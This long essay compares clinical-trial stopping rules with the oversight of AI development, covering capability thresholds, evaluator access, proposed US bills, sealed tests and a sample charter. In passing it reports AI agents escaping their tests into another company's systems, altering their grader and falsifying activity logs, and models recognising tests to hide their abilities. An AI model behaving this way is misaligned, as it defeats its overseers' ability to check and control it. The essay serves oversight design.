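Developers can write exact rules for how often to test and how to count the results, but deciding what the tests should measure is harder.

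### Vague thresholds and exact ones

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself shows how hard it is to fix stopping criteria in advance. A model crosses it by becoming a better research scientist than any human, or by making new generations of models arrive five times as fast for several months. In 2026 critics objected that OpenAI had not defined a generation, explained how to compare one release with another, or specified how many months "several" means. If it means six, the company would make progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old rate before the threshold applied. Measurement is also poor. Even for training efficiency, one of the better-measured trends, plausible estimates differ by a factor of three.

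One proposed replacement would halt development once a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold is arbitrary, but so is the 0.05 threshold for p-values in trials, which is still useful because everyone can see whether a result has crossed it. The practical problem is that testers would need a large set of two-month tasks and reliable figures for how long people take to do them.

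Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, offer another fairly exact definition, from a workshop with 20 participants. AI has automated most of a company's research if losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The company could estimate the effect of losing the agents by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for a week, but it would mostly have to guess the effect of the layoffs. But Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so meeting the definition would not commit anyone to stop.

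In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity, which developers already calculate. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

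Assuming natural logarithms, 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and 0.68 would mean about 51%. Developers would agree not to pass a given value until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki did not name the first limit or say when it should apply.

Even this number needs an agreed definition. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 1,040. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second has passed a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of words instead would fix this,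 but the companies would have to agree to do so before either reached the limit.

Gaming is a more serious worry. In a reply to the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make perplexity worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about, and that the limit would not restrict later stages of training. Pachocki himself acknowledges, among other weaknesses, that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity.

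A perplexity limit would be much easier to enforce than OpenAI's current threshold, but it would protect people only as long as perplexity continued to track dangerous abilities. CAST, the heart drug trial, shows the risk of relying on such a measure, because doctors could count extra heartbeats exactly but suppressing them did not save lives.

### What a controlled experiment costs

A clinical trial compares treated patients with a control group, but there is no control group for a dangerous model's effect on the whole world. Some events don't need a comparison, such as a model breaking into a stranger's computer, because a well-behaved model should never do that. Researchers can create a control group to test whether AI helps amateurs make biological weapons.

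*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind by the research group Active Site. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their samples did not.

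The endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, whereas the planners had expected 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it cannot rule out that AI helped. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group for 80% power. The team afterwards devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

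Hong and colleagues made one of the tasks easier after the trial had finished, setting the amount of virus participants had to produce at a fifth of the original target. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either result. By contrast, an AI company that revises a threshold usually knows how its model has scored.

A study with a different endpoint got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, which roughly quadrupled their odds of being correct. Both studies could be right, since knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. But a company free to choose between these endpoints after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Laboratory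 work is closer to the feared harm, so laboratory results should probably determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, with the computer tasks as an early warning.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent more than a year on it. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Two new models were released during the trial, and the team gave participants access to them. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing and releasing a model. An interim analysis would hardly have helped, because all the participants started together.

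Developers therefore can't run a trial like this before every release, but they could run one every six months and use faster tests in between. This schedule is reasonable if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards or withdraw the model when the results come in. The company can't do either once it has published the model's weights.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. It is also becoming harder to detect from what models write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

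Suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities every time. Under the schedule of five tests with a two-alarm limit, the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 0.7% to about 50%, and more tests of the same kind would barely lower that share.

Developers can respond by monitoring models in ordinary use and examining their internal activity. They can also decide in advance what to do if they can't tell whether a model recognised the test. One option is to presume the model unsafe and not pass it. That would delay some harmless models, but it would give companies a strong reason to develop tests that models can't recognise.

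### Rivals and coordinated pausing

An AI company that stops development may let a less careful one take the lead, whereas a drug company that stops a dangerous trial does not make its competitors' drugs more dangerous. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial because American companies are so close together, and that he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. The risk of losing the lead has some force as an objection, but only to a company binding itself alone, and it does not justify leaving the criteria vague.

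Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose that developers stop together:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
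5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor whom they all hire, or the law. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might violate antitrust law, but a shared auditor could reduce that risk.

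Alaga and Schuett do not suggest a threshold for failure, which is the most important part of the scheme. They call defining failure one of the hardest parts. False alarms would also be more disruptive than if only one company had to pause. If five developers each test a safe model and the false alarm rate is 5%, there is a 23% chance that at least one false alarm will stop the whole industry. A second laboratory should therefore confirm a failure before the other developers pause, although the developer of the failed model could pause immediately.

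Companies could negotiate such a rule through the White House accord on AI safety, which six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Mint reports that President Trump described it as "morally binding".

### Approval before release

If the law required developers to test their models and pause after a failure, AI regulation would start to resemble the FDA's control of new drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of control approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. They argue that companies test more under this system because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would on their own. They also argue that a company that will need approval for its next product has a reason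 to behave well now.

They also list the conditions that make this work for drugs, several of which AI does not meet. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers keep modifying their models, and other companies build products on top of them. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can injure someone and can measure them, whereas an AI system could cause a kind of harm nobody has thought to test for. A drug's side effects mostly affect the person who takes it, but harm from AI can spread to others.

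Drug trials are also not designed to detect deliberate misuse, as *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* points out. People who want to misuse a model will search for its weakest point, so a low average failure rate can be misleading.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on an industry with few firms. AI fits this condition better than the others, because very few companies can train the most advanced models. Changes to the product also seem manageable. Drug companies need new studies when they modify a drug, and an AI rule could specify which changes require a new test. Unknown harms are the hardest problem, and monitoring boards in clinical trials also have to rely on judgement for these.

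### When to give up on safety research

A pause is useful only if researchers use the time well, and they may need to abandon work that isn't succeeding. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said it had shifted away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how models work. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

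A futility rule for research would need an endpoint, a deadline and a measure of progress, and interpretability researchers never agreed on these. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes high hopes in 2023, followed by two disappointing years. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and for practical tasks such as lie detection the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had also given up on complete explanations and turned to more practical problems, as its members explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

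A rule that assumed the current trend would continue might well have ended this research in 2025. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that about 90% of the neurons in one language model seem to have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata had earlier left the field "pessimistic", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Some people at OpenAI called the result historic, while interpretability researchers were more restrained, according to Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026). It is too early to know how useful the finding will be, but it should make people less confident about predicting the next ten years from two bad ones.

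Anthropic's reasons include both futility and urgency. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and Lindsey also says the company needs interpretability now, to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor models whose written reasoning reveals less than it used to. If the team had written a criterion beforehand, it would have been easier to tell how much each reason mattered. For example, the team might have agreed that by a certain date its methods should find planted faults in test models more often than the best simple alternative.

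Such a rule should be cautious and non-binding, because the loss from giving up too early could be far greater than the expense of another year of salaries and computing. It also need not end the work completely. A trial that stops recruiting is difficult to restart, but a laboratory can keep a few people on an unpromising idea and expand the team if the results improve.

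## An outside board for AI developers, and results kept from them

The argument for copying clinical trials assumes that people with no stake in the outcome can apply a developer's stopping criteria, and that their judgement is safer if the people building the model don't see the results. AI companies began to test the first assumption in autumn 2026, when they let outside evaluators into their offices, but they have hardly tested the second.

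### Who checks AI developers now

A company's own safety committee is closest to the decision. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns. Such a committee can ask for any data it wants and act within hours. But its members are directors of the company, so they have much the same reasons as its managers to read an unclear result favourably.

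Most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When companies have shared more, it has been under private contracts that let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The companies also publish long reports, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

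In September 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who work inside large banks. Every leading company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

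Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have office space and computers at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can use most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

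OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

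There is already some evidence that outsiders can find faults that a company missed or accepted. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model that provided little evidence because of its size, questions and framing. METR could publish this objection but could not make Anthropic act on it.

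Outsiders also have to trust much of what a company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet technically feasible.

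### A supervisor who can stop a model

Bank supervisors can act on their findings as well as publish them. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank can't stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can question the bank, then warn it, then give it orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have none of these powers.

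Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
2. Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. If the company has never used or tested a stop, it can say so instead. Three measures are meant to make such answers possible.

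The first is a record of every important decision, which the company starts before it acts. The company records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still undo it. The public sees a summary, but the challengers' names stay private so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it later. Every AI agent also gets a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

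The second measure is a supervisor, an independent team inside each company with an employee's access. The participating companies would pay into one fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive.

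The third measure records two lengths of time. The first is how long a model takes to build, from the start of training until it is ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it specified beforehand. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can be a poor one. Together they can indicate that a company is carrying unanswered questions about one model into the next, a problem Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt.

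Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and one team needs three months to review each. After a year the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end a month after the next model was finished. The company therefore also publishes a completion rule, which lists what must be done before the company takes the next step. It might require certain tests, a review of any serious incident, and a decision about each known uncertainty. This rule is the closest thing in the proposal to a trial's stopping boundary, because it can require a pause and the company writes it before the results exist.

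A company could publish its records, clocks and completion rule without waiting for anyone else. The power to stop needs a contract, which would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. This partly addresses competition from rivals, since the first company to sign would not have to stop alone. But a company facing a very expensive stop might withdraw or move its work abroad, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need a law.

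They support the proposal with fifty older institutions, from football referees to nuclear launch keys. Some are quite close parallels. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine them and expel those that failed, and laws later took over this role. But Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples "not evidence that arrangements developed in other sectors can be transferred directly to AI". They chose the fifty to illustrate principles, so the list can't show how often such arrangements work. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review and could benefit if companies adopted it.

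The list includes registering trials in advance but not monitoring boards. The same caution applies to monitoring boards, because AI models differ so much from drugs. The boards are a reason to try something similar with AI, and they offer examples of specific mistakes to avoid.

The power to stop is also useless if nobody uses it. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act as well as its decisions to stop.

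The table compares four arrangements.

| | Who chooses them | Who pays | What they see | Can they stop a model? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committee | The company | The company | Potentially everything | Sometimes | What the company decides |
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on it financially | Most internal systems | No | METR's findings, with narrow redactions |
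| Auditors (Brundage and colleagues) | The company, on standard terms that limit shopping around | Still open; they want alternatives to payment by the company | Private records, model internals and staff interviews | No | A summary or redacted report |
| Supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Someone other than the company | A pooled fund | What an employee sees | Yes, for listed actions | Summaries of decisions, and every override |

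A trial's monitoring board can only recommend stopping, so outside evaluators of AI systems can also be useful without formal power to stop a developer. But a drug company that ignores its board still faces a regulator that can refuse to approve the drug. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator in law, so they have less reason to follow evaluators' advice.

### Bills that would create one

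By early December 2026, American legislators had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18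 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would have independent organisations do the testing. As introduced in July, FRONTIER let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

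Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the July bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. This criticism is sensible because trial boards usually act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, whereas a regulator that has to wait until a catastrophe is imminent needs very strong evidence of harm, which may come too late.

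A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

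A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The government evidently has some means of blocking models already, because in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A written criterion would be better than improvised pressure, unless it was too strict for anyone to meet in time.

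An order to stop also requires a working off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would make developers of advanced systems maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. External safety auditors may be in place before any of these laws takes effect, because a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire them.

### Capture, expertise, secrecy and speed

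The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually end up acquiring the regulation meant to control them, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow everyone down. For now, both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A company that can pick the most lenient of five evaluators has much the same advantage as one that can repeat a test until its model passes.

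There are ways to reduce this advantage. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A pooled fund would also help, although a few large contributors could still threaten to leave it together.

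Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for money, but they would answer to politicians. In September President Trump said the claim that AI will take over is a "hoax", so an evaluator who reported a serious danger might have faced political pressure. In a letter to the Senate signed by campaign groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, ARI (2026) asked for mandatory, independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. Allowing more than one regulator would partly protect against capture, because a company would have to influence all of them.

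Few people can do this work, and METR already serves both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, cybersecurity executive Jacob Krell says that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a complete audit, but a trial's monitoring board doesn't audit a whole drug company. It can be small because other people collect the data, a statistician prepares it, and the question is narrow. An AI board could be just as small if a larger team of evaluators did the testing for it.

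Some of the tests are also poor. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of whether models secretly work against people's wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* summarises the institute's complaints, which included reliance on anecdotes and a lack of hypotheses and control conditions. Even an independent board can't reach a reliable decision from such tests, but it can refuse to accept them, and a charter could let it do so before the training run begins.

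Companies worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR also keeps that team's work from its other staff.

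Trial boards deal with secrecy by seeing everything and saying little while the trial is running. An AI board could do the same, as long as it told the public whether any redaction had hidden something important. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four developers, stating that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is easier than trusting a company's account of its own redactions.

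Speed may be the hardest problem for an outside board. There were warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If the company's own staff needed two months, an outside board would probably not have been quicker. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

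Evaluators can save time by working inside the company, starting their review during training and monitoring some things automatically. Working inside also lets them see things outsiders can't. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. If the review isn't finished when the model is, the completion rule makes the company wait. The delay costs the company money, which gives it a reason to pay for more checking.

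### Why developers can't be fully blind

A drug company can run a trial without seeing the results because the drug stays the same, whereas an AI developer is still building its product. If a model helps testers plan a biological weapon, the engineers need to know which requests got through before they can repair the safeguards. They also have to monitor training for technical faults, and the figures they use, such as perplexity, reveal a lot about the model.

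Hiding some results from the developer would be dangerous. If a model breaks into another company's computers during training, somebody at the developer has to cut its connection immediately, regardless of the charter's confidentiality rules.

So the fourth premise is false if it means that developers should see nothing. A weaker version may still be true. Developers can use one set of tests to find and repair faults, and let outsiders decide whether the model passes using a second set, whose questions and scores the developers don't see. The second set is called "sealed tests" below.

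### What evaluators can withhold

If engineers know the test questions, they can raise a model's score without improving the model much. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this by writing new school arithmetic problems that closely matched a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of the effect.

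Models can also score lower on a new test because it is harder. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and found that models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. But the models that did better on the old test generally also did better on the new one, and Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were probably just slightly harder. Both studies measured ability, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests. A developer might find it easier to train a model to refuse 200 known requests than to make it good at arithmetic.

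Evaluators can separate the two explanations by writing all the questions together and splitting them at random. Suppose they write 400 dangerous requests, give 200 to the developer for practice and keep the other 200 sealed. If the model then refuses 98% of the practice requests and 85% of the sealed ones, the gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The random split also makes it unlikely that one half is much harder than the other. The developer probably trained the model towards the practice requests, and the 85% is the better guide to how it will treat new ones.

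Evaluators have to keep the questions and the grading from the model as well as from its developers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Evaluators should therefore grade the tests on computers that the model can't reach. A model can still recognise a test it has never seen. eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test* reports Apollo's March 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning 33% of the time in one version of a test.

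Secret test questions are less useful if the developer gets a score after every attempt, because it can keep submitting slightly different versions of its model until one passes by luck. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions and withholding the scores until a fixed decision date.

A company that cannot see the results might spend months training a model that is already certain to fail. A charter can avoid this by setting a boundary at which the evaluators must speak up early, as a trial board does when a treatment is clearly harmful.

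Evaluators could keep interim findings from the people who plan the release. If the sales team hears halfway through training that a model is likely to pass, it may promise customers a date, which gives the company a new reason to make sure the model passes. If managers hear that it is likely to fail, they may press the evaluators to change the test. LIGHT, the obesity drug trial, shows the risk of sharing interim results, because the sponsor used them commercially soon after receiving them. Evaluators could instead give examples of failures to a small repair team that has no say over the release.

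The current agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly cover what the evaluators can see and what they can tell the public. A trial's confidentiality rules also limit what the board can tell the company. Similar rules would be easy to add to the AI agreements, but information would still leak. If the repair team were asked to strengthen the biology filters, everyone on it would learn that the model had failed in biology, and people who work together share information. The evidence from trials is also about how doctors and drug companies react to early results, and engineers may react differently. Withholding questions and scores has clearer benefits, because it removes particular ways of passing a test without making the model safer.

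### A sample charter

This charter is an illustration. The company is imaginary, and the numbers are examples of the kind of detail a real charter would need.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | One training run, from its start to the general release of the model |
| Board | Five members: two specialists in AI testing, one in biological weapons, one in computer security, and a statistician. An independent body appoints them for three years and pays them from a fund to which several developers contribute. They own no shares in any developer |
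| Evaluators | Twelve people with employee-level access, who write and run the sealed tests but have no vote |
| Looks | After 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned computing, and within two days of a serious incident |
| Pausing the run | If a sealed test raises an alarm, the evaluators run two more with new questions. The company pauses unless the model passes both. It also pauses at once if the model breaks into an outside system |
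| Release | Testers must fail to get dangerous help in 410 attempts out of 410 for a limited release, and in 4,100 out of 4,100 for a general one. The company may submit up to three versions at each stage |
| Doubtful tests | If the evaluators can't tell whether the model recognised a test, it has not passed |
| Who sees the results | The board and evaluators see everything. The repair team sees examples of failures, which the evaluators then remove from the tests. Managers and the release team learn only of incidents and pauses until the board decides |
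| Power to stop | A pause binds the company for 30 days. Only the independent body can extend it, and the company can appeal |
| Publication | The board announces each pause and each release decision within a day and publishes its reasons within six months. It marks every redaction and says whether it matters |
| Changes | Nobody who has seen sealed results may change the rules. The company publishes every change |

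As in the earlier example, suppose each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe ones. If the tests are independent, a safe model has about a 2% chance of triggering a pause over the four looks. A model that becomes dangerous by the third look has about a 5% chance of passing both that look and the fourth. That chance would be much higher for a model that could recognise the tests and hide its abilities, so the charter has a rule for doubtful tests.

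The release rule allows for repeated attempts. The earlier figure of about 3,000 failures to rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 assumes a single submission. With three submissions, each can use only a third of the 5% error rate, so ruling out the same success rate takes about 4,100 failures, because 0.999⁴¹⁰⁰ is about 0.017. The same calculation gives 410 failures for a success rate of 1 in 100.

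Three full submissions would need more than 12,000 varied attempts, so software would have to make most of them. Human experts would then check whether the automated attempts were realistic. The board would also need a deadline for its decisions, or it could delay a harmless model indefinitely by asking for more tests.

A developer could adopt all of this charter alone except the pooled fund and the binding pause, which need an outside body and preferably several companies. Anthropic has already accepted employee-level access and publication without a veto. But in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.
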